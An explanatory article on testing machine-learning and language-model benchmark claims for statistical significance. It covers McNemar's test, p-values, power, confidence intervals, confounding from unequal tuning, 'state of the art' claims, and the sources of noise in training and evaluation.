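# Testing machine learning claims for statistical significance

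## What does a significance test say about two models?

A statistical significance test compares an observed result with the results that chance alone would produce. Researchers in medicine, psychology and many other fields have used such tests since the 1920s and 1930s to decide whether to treat a difference between two groups as real. Machine learning researchers face the same decision when one model scores higher than another on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, but few of them use a test to make it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots), found that only 16.0% of those benchmarks came with any statistical testing.

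Suppose that two language models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions, with this result:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 640 | 80 |
| A wrong | 60 | 220 |

Model A scores 72% and model B scores 70%. Anyone choosing between them, or hoping to publish a claim that A's design is an improvement, needs to know whether A is really better.

### A score from a sample

A is better on these 1,000 questions, with 720 correct answers to the other model's 700, and no significance test can change that. But A may not be better on the other questions people will ask the models, which these 1,000 are meant to represent.

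Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats benchmark questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls a "question universe". A's true score is the share of that universe it would get right, and 72% is an estimate of it. Another 1,000 questions would happen to include a few more that suit A, or a few more that suit B, and both scores would change. Dietterich (1998) pointed out in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* that one classifier can beat another on a randomly drawn test set even though the two would do equally well on the whole population.

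This effect can be large on real leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) recomputed the ranking on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, over many random redraws of its tasks. The leading tier held 13 models when the calculation treated every task as independent, but only 4 when it allowed for similarities between tasks from the same code repository.

The answer also depends on what the claim is about. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the benchmark's questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions), and notes that two models can differ significantly in the first but not the second. According to *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026), the fixed set of questions is the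 right target for an audit of a particular item bank, for instance, and the wider population is the right one when the problems represent a kind of task. The following test addresses claims about the population, such as "A is better at this sort of question."

### A coin flip for each disagreement

The 640 questions that both models got right add 640 to each total, and the 220 that both got wrong add nothing to either, so neither group can favour one model. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares models on pairs of sentences, states that the pairs on which two measurements agree "carry no information about a difference between them". All the evidence about which model is better comes from the 140 discordant questions, those that only one model answered correctly.

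Each model's accuracy in the question universe is the probability that both models are right plus the probability that only that model is right. The first term is the same for A and B, so the two models are equally accurate exactly when "only A is right" and "only B is right" are equally probable. In that case, each discordant question is equally likely to favor A or B, like the flip of a fair coin.

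When there are few flips, we can count the outcomes by hand. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an illustration with 20 problems, in which a repair method called DRAGO succeeds on 8 problems that the plain model fails, and the plain model succeeds on 1 that DRAGO fails. Treating these nine problems as fair coin flips gives 512 equally likely outcomes. Nine of those have 8 heads, one has 9 heads, and another ten are just as lopsided towards tails. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 is therefore 20 in 512, or 3.9%.

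For A and B there are 140 flips, and a fair coin would give 70 heads on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of about 5.9. A's 80 wins lie 1.7 standard deviations above 70. The coin gives 80 or more heads about 5.4% of the time and 60 or fewer equally often, so a split at least as uneven as 80 to 60 turns up in about 11% of cases. Both directions count because B could just as well have come out ahead. A 70–70 tie would happen only about 7% of the time, so equal models will normally show some gap. Researchers call this calculation McNemar's test, after the formulas McNemar published in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947). It is one of several tests suited to comparing two models on the same questions.

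### The terms, applied to A and B

The null hypothesis is what the researcher tries to reject. Here, it is that A and B are equally accurate across the question universe. That hypothesis can be true even when the models disagree on some questions, as A and B do on one in seven.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. For A and B it is 0.11. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in the American Statistical Association's official position, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, define this probability "under a specified statistical model". Greenland, Senn and colleagues explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016) that the calculation assumes every part of that model is true, along with the null hypothesis. For A and B, this includes assuming that the questions were drawn independently and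 that nobody ran twenty comparisons and picked this one because of its gap. A small p-value can mean that the null hypothesis or any of these other assumptions is false.

The significance level is the false positive rate that the researcher accepts in advance, usually 5%. Since the p-value of 0.11 is above 0.05, the difference between A and B is not statistically significant. A split of 82 to 58 would not have been significant either, with a p-value of about 0.052, but 83 to 57 would have been, at about 0.035. A single question can change the result, which is part of why many statisticians dislike the threshold. Ronald Fisher used the p-value as a graded measure of evidence against a hypothesis. The threshold chosen in advance comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who wanted a rule that would limit errors over many uses. Modern practice combines the two, and Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues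 (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, blame much of the confusion about p-values on this combination.

A test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive, or type I error, is a significant result when the models are actually equal. A false negative, or type II error, is a non-significant result when they actually differ. The result for A and B was not significant, so the only possible error is a false negative.

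The probability of that error depends on the experiment's power, which is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size is real. If A is truly 2 points better and the models disagree on 14% of questions, an experiment with 1,000 questions has a power of a little under 40%, so it would miss the difference more often than find it. Even with the conventional target of 80% power, experiments often give conflicting results. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two teams each have 80% power to detect a real effect, both will find it in at most 64% of cases, and in 32% of cases only one will.

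Effect size is how large the difference is, in points or relative to the spread of the data. Here, A leads by 2.0 points. The difference on a single question is +1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so A's lead is only about 0.05 standard deviations.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to random variation. Miller computes it by dividing the variance of the question-by-question differences by the number of questions and taking the square root. The squared difference is 1 on the 140 discordant questions and 0 on the rest, so the variance is 0.14 − 0.02² = 0.1396, and the standard error is √(0.1396 / 1,000), or about 1.2 points.

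A 95% confidence interval is computed so that, over repeated experiments, it contains the true value 95% of the time. It is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives −0.3 to 4.3 points. The interval includes zero, which is consistent with a p-value above 0.05. But it also includes a difference of 4 points, so the experiment has not shown that the models are equal.

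Real benchmarks of this size have similar resolution. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test with 899 questions, reports that it cannot distinguish two models at the 95% level if their scores differ by less than roughly 2 points. On the 268 questions of *DRBENCHER* (2026), which tests models on looking up facts and calculating with them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.243. The 9.5-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gave a p-value below 0.001.

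### Misreadings of the p-value

The p-value calculation assumes that the models are equal, so 0.11 is not the probability that they are equal, and 0.89 is not the probability that A is better. Calculating the probability that the models are equal also requires knowing how plausible a difference was before the experiment and how likely the data would be if there were a real difference.

The example shows how much prior beliefs matter. Suppose that either A wins each discordant question with probability 4/7, the rate observed, or the null hypothesis is true and each one is a fair coin flip. An 80–60 split is about four times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the null. The p-value is 0.11 whatever a researcher believed beforehand. But a researcher who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the null a probability of about 19%, while one who expected only one modification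 in ten to help should give it about 68%.

Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculated the chance that a result with a p-value close to 0.05 is a false positive when the experiment has 78% power. The chance was 26% if a real effect was as likely as not beforehand, and 76% if its prior probability was 10%. Among all experiments with a p-value of 0.05 or less, the chances are 6% and 36%. Colquhoun argues for counting only p-values close to the observed one, since a researcher who observed 0.047 did not observe 0.001, and that seems right for judging a single result.

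Even people trained in statistics often misinterpret significance tests. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, mostly from psychology and medicine. One of those studies asked about six false statements on the meaning of a significant result, and 80.0% of methodology instructors, 89.7% of research psychologists and every psychology student gave at least one wrong answer. Confidence intervals are understood no better. The interval from −0.3 to 4.3 either contains the true difference between A and B or does not, and the 95% describes how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference over many experiments. When Hoekstra and colleagues showed Dutch students and researchers six false statements about such an interval, only about 2% recognised all six as false.

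A low p-value does not guarantee that a result will replicate, meaning that a fresh experiment of the same size would again find a significant difference in the same direction. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) used data from more than 40,000 medical trials to estimate the chance of replication. It was 29% after a p-value of 0.05 and 23% after a p-value of 0.1, which is close to the p-value for A and B. The standard calculation, which assumes nothing about how large effects usually are, gives 50% and 41%. Medical trials are a poor guide to the exact rates for benchmarks, where typical differences may be larger or smaller, but both methods give chances far below the 95% that a reader might infer from p = 0.05. The direction of a result is more dependable than its significance. At a p-value of 0.1, the estimated effect in these trials had the right sign about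 90% of the time.

The p-value also doesn't measure how much better A is. With the same 80–60 split, A would lead by 10 points on a benchmark of 200 questions and by 0.2 points on one of 10,000. The p-value would be 0.11 in both cases, because the test uses only the 140 questions on which the models disagree.

If the test has 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, with the same 2-point gap and rate of disagreement, A alone is right on 800 and B alone on 600. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about once in ten million tries, so the result is highly significant, but the best estimate of A's lead is still 2.0 points. The estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 0.4 points instead of 1.2 and a confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.7. A buyer who needs a gain of 3 points to justify A's higher price can now rule out a gain that large, which they could not do after 1,000 questions.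 The highly significant result therefore gives them a good reason to stay with B.

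## What must a claim state before an experiment can test it?

Nobody can test the claim that a new way of training language models "makes models more robust" unless the claim also states which method the new one is compared with, what the models are robust to, and what result would disprove it. *Position* (2025), a proposal for a conference track on refutations, describes a real case. InstaHide was a method for keeping training data private, and in 2020 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that its creators had made no falsifiable claim about it. Without a definition of what InstaHide protected, nobody could show that an attack had broken it.

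Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, recommend completing the sentence "If the hypothesis is right, then I should expect to observe..." before collecting any data. Researchers also need to decide what they would expect to observe if the hypothesis is wrong. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark in which language models propose experiments, requires each proposal to include the smallest experiment that could settle the hypothesis, one decisive measurement, a result that would support the hypothesis and a result that would reject it.

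The result that would reject a claim matters because some experiments are too easy to pass. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, which holds that a claim gains credibility only from a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. Five misspelled questions would not be a severe test of robustness, since even a fragile model might answer all five correctly.

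### What "robust" means

To test a claim about robustness, the team first has to choose a kind of disturbance, such as spelling mistakes, and then a measure. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) lists "Method A is more robust than method B in setting X" as a hypothesis that researchers could test, but only after they define the setting and terms such as "performs better".

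Which model does better can depend on the measure. Suppose that model A, produced by the new method, scores 72% on the 1,000 original questions and 65% on misspelled copies of them, while model B, produced by the standard method, scores 70% and 64%. A scores higher on the misspelled questions, but it loses 7 points and B loses only 6. A company whose customers type carelessly should prefer A because of its higher score on misspelled questions. For a claim about robustness, the loss is the better measure, because a method that adds 2 points on both sets of questions improves the model without making it more robust.

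### Two models, two methods or many tasks

A claim can compare two trained classifiers or two learning algorithms. Dietterich illustrated the difference with two imaginary products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds the same classifier into every machine, so it needs the best classifier. A company that sells an email program that learns to filter each user's junk mail needs the best learning algorithm, because each copy of the program will learn from different messages.

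Dietterich's taxonomy contains nine questions. Eight concern a single domain and come from three choices: whether the researcher is studying classifiers or algorithms, whether the aim is to estimate accuracy or to choose between two candidates, and whether data is plentiful or scarce. Scarce data complicates the statistics because the same examples have to be used for both training and testing, whereas a researcher with plentiful data can set some aside purely for testing. The ninth question is which of two algorithms will do better on new domains, and Dietterich called it perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning.

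Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, reduces the list to three: comparing predictors (finished models) on one task, comparing learning algorithms on one task, and comparing learning algorithms across tasks. Williams explains what each requires using the distinction between fixed and random factors from experimental design. A fixed factor has particular values that interest the researcher, such as the new method and the standard one. A random factor has values sampled from a larger set, and the researcher wants the conclusion to hold for the whole set. The experiment has to draw several values of each random factor to show how much the result depends on which value was drawn.

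| Version of the claim | Fixed factor | What the experiment must resample |
|---|---|---|
| Model A loses less accuracy than model B | The two models | Test questions |
| The new method produces models that lose less accuracy on this task | The two methods | Training data and random seeds, as well as test questions |
| The new method does so across many tasks | The two methods | Tasks |

The 1,000 questions provide evidence only about the first version. Ten thousand more would give a more precise estimate of the gap between A and B, but the team would still have only one model from each method, and a second training run might reverse the order. The third version has a further problem because nobody has defined the population from which benchmark datasets come, so it is unclear to which other datasets a result should extend. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) consider this problem fundamental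 in *Position*, a critique of how the field does experiments. The team can reduce it by limiting its claim to, say, multiple-choice exams in English.

Questions can be a fixed or a random factor. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and accuracy across the wider population of questions generalized accuracy. Suppose model A always gives the same answer to the same question. One pass through the 1,000 questions then measures its benchmark accuracy exactly, with no standard error. The estimate of its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of about 1.4 points, because other questions would have given a different score.

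Models often give different answers to the same question, so benchmark accuracy usually has some uncertainty, though less than generalized accuracy. NIST points out that the usual standard error formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also separated the two kinds of variation for 22 language models on three benchmarks, using generalized linear mixed models that estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from one benchmark, a set of word problems about tables and a set of logical arguments to check. On the table problems, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logical arguments, the questions differed less in difficulty, and the models were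 less consistent on each one. An evaluator with money for more runs should therefore spend more of it on new questions for the table problems, and can gain more from repeating questions for the logical arguments.

### What else differs between A and B

By using the word "makes," the team claims causation. Suppose the team spent weeks tuning the settings of its own method but ran the standard method with default settings. Any gap could then come from the method or from the extra tuning. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that something other than the factor under study differs between the two sides.

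The effect of unequal tuning can be as large as the improvements that papers report. Many papers had reported that a new optimizer (the algorithm that updates a model's weights during training) trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. But in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made AdamW up to twice as fast for a small model by tuning only the learning rate (the size of each update) in a recipe that many of those papers had used for their baseline. After they tuned all eleven optimizers they studied, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup was about 1.1 times.

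A fair comparison gives each method the same tuning effort rather than identical settings. The optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) also recommends giving baselines the same effort.

Published scores can mislead in the same way. The creators of The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations, released it with baseline scores that were meant as illustrations and had involved little or no tuning. Later papers treated them as scores to beat. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) tried a few dozen configurations per dataset for one of the baseline designs, with the same 12-hour limit on each run and less input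 data. They got lower error than both published versions of the design on 15 of 17 tasks, and at least 75 times lower on one of them. A new design that beat the published scores might therefore have lost to the old design with a little tuning. Pincha and colleagues trained each chosen configuration only once, so the random seed could explain some of the smaller improvements, but it could not plausibly explain a 75-fold one.

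If the method has several components, the team also needs an ablation study, which removes or replaces one component at a time and measures the change. Suppose the method combines misspelled training text with longer training. If either component alone would produce the whole gain, removing just one will change nothing, and the team may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Training all four versions (neither component, each one alone, and both) avoids this mistake. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using the same seeds, conditions and statistics for ablations as for the main result, and warns that an ablation on one benchmark does not show that the component helps on another.

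A significance test cannot detect any of these problems. A's 2-point lead on 10,000 questions would have the same tiny p-value if it came entirely from tuning. A larger experiment would make a confounded gap more significant without removing the confound.

### The smallest difference that matters

The team must also state how large an improvement it is claiming. Before the experiment, researchers choose the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would matter for the claim. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) used this quantity, which it called the "minimally relevant effect size", to plan comparisons of algorithms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using the smallest change that would alter the decision, not the difference one hopes to report.

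Williams gives one percentage point of accuracy as a possible boundary for treating two classifiers as equivalent, but adds that the right boundary depends on the starting accuracy. One more point removes 20% of the errors of a classifier with 95% accuracy, but only 4% of the errors of one with 75% accuracy.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of how code review differs between small and large software projects, justifies the smallest effect it treats as meaningful in two ways. For one test, the researchers' plan set this effect at an odds ratio of 1.15 for each tenfold increase in project size, because a smaller effect would change the share they were measuring by less than one percentage point. For another test, they used the effect size they had estimated in an earlier round of the study. The second reason is weaker, because an earlier estimate may be too high and does not show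 that an effect of that size matters to anyone.

The team can now state a testable claim: with equal tuning effort for both methods, the new method reduces the accuracy lost to spelling mistakes in English multiple-choice exams by at least 2 points, on average over training runs. A confidence interval entirely below 2 points would count against the claim, even if the difference between the methods were statistically significant.

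*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion.

### What "state of the art" leaves out

The most common claim in the field, that something is "state of the art", is vague. Depending on the conference and year, about 20% to 53% of the papers that six major AI conferences accepted from 2021 to 2025 made this claim in the abstract. *Position* (Oh, 2026) argues that readers may take the phrase to mean four things: that the model has the best average score, that its lead is large enough to matter, that it wins on most tasks, and that its rank does not depend on a few tasks. Researchers usually check only the first.

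Oh tested the other three checks on ten public leaderboards for language, speech, vision, video generation, tabular data and time series. On each one, Oh compared every pair of the top 20 models (14 on the two time-series leaderboards), for 1,702 pairs in all. The model with the better average score counted as the winner, and the pair failed a check if the winner did not exceed the threshold.

| Assumption about the winner | Diagnostic | Threshold | Pairs that fail |
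|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead is large | Cohen's d: the average gap across tasks, divided by the standard deviation of the gaps | 0.2 | 26% |
| It wins on most tasks | Win rate: the share of tasks on which it is better | 60% | 38% |
| Its rank is stable | Breakdown point: the smallest share of tasks whose removal reverses the ranking | 20% | 47% |
| At least one of the three fails | | | 52% |

The overall failure rate ranged from 39% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to 75% on one of the time-series leaderboards, and it was above 50% on six of the ten. The ten results are not all independent, because three of the leaderboards come from one benchmark for tabular data and two use the same time-series forecasts with different error measures.

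Oh also tried a win-rate threshold of 50%, which requires only a bare majority of tasks. This lowers the overall failure rate from 52% to 49%, and five of the ten leaderboards have failure rates below 50%. However, Oh writes that the rates are above 50% even for the most lenient single threshold.

The win rate has so little influence because 797 of the 891 failing pairs fail the stability check, the strictest of the three. If the gaps across tasks follow a bell curve, removing the winner's best 20% of tasks reverses the ranking whenever Cohen's d is below about 0.35. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a d of only about 0.25, so it is not enough to pass. Without the stability check, the overall failure rate would be between 38% and 52%. The finding that more than half of pairs fail therefore depends on the thresholds, but more than a third would fail even without the strictest check. The rate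 also depends on which models are compared. On MMLU, it was 53% for the top 10 models and 20% for the top 60, as one would expect if the top models are the closest together.

These diagnostics do not replace a significance test. On the speech leaderboard, which has eight datasets, 54% of pairs passed all three checks, but a standard test across datasets found a significant difference in only 9%. On MMLU, 61% of pairs passed and 75% differed significantly. A model can look consistently better by luck when there are few tasks, and a small, uneven lead across many tasks can still be real.

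One objection is that many users care only about average performance. Oh accepts that the average helps them find good models, and asks only that authors who rely on it write "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state of the art". Oh did not survey readers about whether they take "state of the art" to mean more than that, but the narrower phrase is accurate either way and takes no extra work.

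### Exploring and confirming

A precise claim can still mislead if the researchers wrote it after seeing the results. Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, while confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand, usually on new data. Herrmann and colleagues argue that most empirical work in machine learning is exploratory but presented as confirmatory.

Their main example is the typical paper that introduces a new method. Its authors try many variants, keep the one that works and report a comparison that it wins, sometimes with a significance test. The p-value assumes one planned comparison, so the earlier trials largely invalidate it. Lange and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier critique, add three reasons why such a paper can rarely confirm its own claim. A new method has no earlier evidence from which to plan a proper test. Its authors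 know it better than its rivals and want it to win. The datasets in the final comparison have often already influenced its design.

Lange and colleagues reviewed 115 articles from two biostatistics journals, almost all from 2023. In 106 of them, the authors evaluated a method they had proposed in the same article. Only one article stated its hypotheses explicitly, and none described its own research as exploratory or confirmatory. Many authors called their results "as expected", so they probably had hypotheses they didn't write down. The survey is only indirect evidence about machine learning because it covers biostatistics, and most of the studies used simulated data.

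Herrmann and colleagues' evidence from machine learning is mainly individual reviews and replications in which a reported advantage disappeared. They also cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, metric and way of averaging. The comparison shows how much freedom researchers have to find a favourable result, but not how often they use it.

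Forde and Paganini want machine learning papers to include more hypothesis tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply, in effect, that adding a test to an exploratory study does little good, and that the field needs more confirmatory studies. They recommend neutral comparisons, in which researchers about equally familiar with several existing methods compare them according to a plan they fixed in advance. They also want journals and conferences to accept openly exploratory work, so that authors have less reason to present it as confirmatory.

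The team with the new training method therefore cannot confirm its claim with the experiments that led to it. If the team chose among variants by their scores on the misspelled questions, the winning variant's score is probably too high. The team can publish that score as an exploratory result. To confirm the claim, it needs new questions, new training runs, a rival method with equal tuning, and a written plan, which it could also register publicly before the experiment.

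## Where does the variation in results come from?

If the team repeated its comparison of models A and B from the beginning, it might train on a different sample of text, start from different initial weights, pick different test questions and get different answers from the models. Any of these could change the 2-point gap. Averaging over several runs reduces the variation from a source only if that source changes from run to run. For example, averaging five runs on the same 1,000 questions reduces the effect of chance in the models' answers, but not in the choice of questions.

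An experiment meets the sources in this order:

| Source | Does averaging more runs remove it? |
|---|---|
| Training data and its order | Yes, if each run trains on a new sample in a new order |
| Random seed, which sets the initial weights | Yes, if each run trains a new model |
| Hyperparameter search (trying out training settings) | Only if each run repeats the search |
| Choice of test questions | No, only more questions reduce it |
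| Sampling of answers | Yes, even with a single trained model |
| Prompt | Only if the runs use different wordings |
| Answer extraction | No, every run repeats the same error |
| Grader | Random errors yes, consistent preferences no |
| Hardware and agent environment | Random fluctuations yes, fixed limits on time or memory no |

### Training

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of variation in training on five tasks: two with images, two with short texts and one about which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source inside the training procedure, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. Redrawing the training and test examples caused the most variation, largely because a test set of limited size measures accuracy imprecisely. Changing the initial weights caused about as much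 variance as changing the order of the training examples, generally less than half as much as redrawing the data. They also ran 20 independent searches with each of three common methods for choosing hyperparameters, and results varied between searches about as much as they did when the initial weights changed. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement that papers had reported on these benchmarks.

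Researchers usually search for hyperparameters once and then train the best configuration with several seeds, so chance differences in that one search affect every run. If V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has a variance of V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k. As k grows, this approaches ρV instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand runs are no better than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 runs with different initial weights were at best about as precise as two full repetitions that included the search. Varying everything except the search was as precise as 2 to 100 full repetitions, depending on the task, and 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 full repetitions.

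They also proposed a criterion for deciding whether method A is better than method B, based on the probability of outperforming, which is the share of paired runs in which A beats B. A counts as better if the confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. In their simulations, comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of real improvements. The new criterion gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30%. The 75% threshold is a convention, which they chose because it separated noise from published improvements on their five tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, it corresponds to an average lead of about one standard deviation of the scores across runs, so a tiny improvement can pass if the results are very stable.

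More recent experiments show that the sources of variation in training do not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small language models under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error in predicting text) was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Changing either one is enough to alter the course of training, and so already produces most of the variation. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the same pattern for image generators, where adding up three sources measured separately overstates their joint effect by 14%.

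How much the random seed affects a score depends on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found large differences in accuracy, even with the data order fixed, although scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, were relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds and found that a new training stage improved HellaSwag scores with every seed, while its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A gain of half a point may therefore disappear when the seed changes, while large gains remain.

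Random choices also affect the results of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and compression. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed was roughly twice as large as the error bar papers usually report. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two methods of storing a model's weights with less precision, both of which use a small sample of text for calibration. Singh drew five samples for each of eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight combinations, which method did better depended on the sample.

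### Questions and answers

Bouthillier and colleagues wrote that when someone else has trained the models, as with those sold through an API, the test data is the only remaining source of variation. This is true of a classifier that always gives the same label to the same image. But a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so its answers to the same prompt also vary.

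The law of total variance separates the two kinds of luck:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to one question

The first term is the variance of the model's probability of success, p, across questions. The second is the variance of repeated answers to the same question, p(1 − p), averaged over all questions. Model A's score of 72% gives a total variance of 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20, however it divides between the two terms, so the standard error of one run is the 1.4 points given earlier. Averaging repeated answers doesn't reduce this error if A always answers a question the same way, but enough of them bring it close to zero if A has a 72% chance of answering each question correctly.

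Miller considers an intermediate case, in which p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Asking each question K times and averaging the answers divides only the second variance by K.

| Answers per question | Variance of a question's average score | Reduction | Standard error with 1,000 questions |
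|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 | none | 1.58 points |
| 2 | 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 | 1/3 | 1.29 points |
| 4 | 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8 | 1/2 | 1.12 points |
| 6 | 1/12 + 1/36 = 1/9 | 5/9 | 1.05 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2/3 | 0.91 points |

The first few repetitions help most, and repetition can never cut the variance by more than 2/3. Asking 6,000 different questions once each would take as much compute as asking 1,000 questions six times, and would give a standard error of 0.65 points. Repetition mainly helps when good new questions are scarce. Miller also warns against treating the 6,000 repeated answers as independent. The researcher has to average the answers to each question first, for the same reason that related questions need special treatment in a significance test.

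If a model answers a multiple-choice question in its first token, a researcher can score it by the probability it gives to the correct option instead of sampling its answer repeatedly. This removes the variation that comes from sampling answers, but it doesn't work when the model reasons before answering.

### Why a lower temperature does not help

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation between answers, unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature. In a true/false test with the same uniform spread of p, a model at temperature 0 always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. Half the questions now score 1 and the other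 half 0, so the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the score. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, the average accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0. In practice the score can also fall. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

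Temperature 0 doesn't make the answers identical either. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs for some agents at temperature 0. One cause is rounding. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the result of a calculation, which can change a token and then everything after it. Batch size varies unpredictably because the load on the server does, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in Willison, 2025). Engineers can prevent this, but it slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Preventing it makes a run repeatable but doesn't reduce the larger variance between questions.

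### How large the two parts are in practice

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025, revised October 2026) measured question noise and answer noise for more than 100,000 pairs of language models across many benchmarks. Wang used paired comparison, taking the difference between the two models on each question, and split the variance of that difference into the two kinds of noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data included about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem.

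In comparisons of two models, the sampling of answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Because language models are trained on similar data with similar methods, the same questions tend to be hard for them, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The randomness in each model's answers does not. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from the sampling of answers. Sampling several answers to each question therefore helps more when comparing two models than Miller's example for a single score would suggest.

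Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
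| Paired comparison, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Neither pairing nor averaging gets below 8 points on its own, because pairing reduces only the question noise and averaging reduces only the answer noise.

The total noise was easy to predict because, with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about the same as that of one model's score. For A and B, this rule gives 1.4 points instead of the 1.2 calculated earlier, because they disagree less than models with such scores typically do.

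The split between answer noise and question noise is less stable than their total. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variation came from answer noise at temperature 0.8 and from question noise at 0.2, but the total barely changed, as expected from Miller's argument. Wang's data come only from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, and the analysis ignores similarities between related questions.

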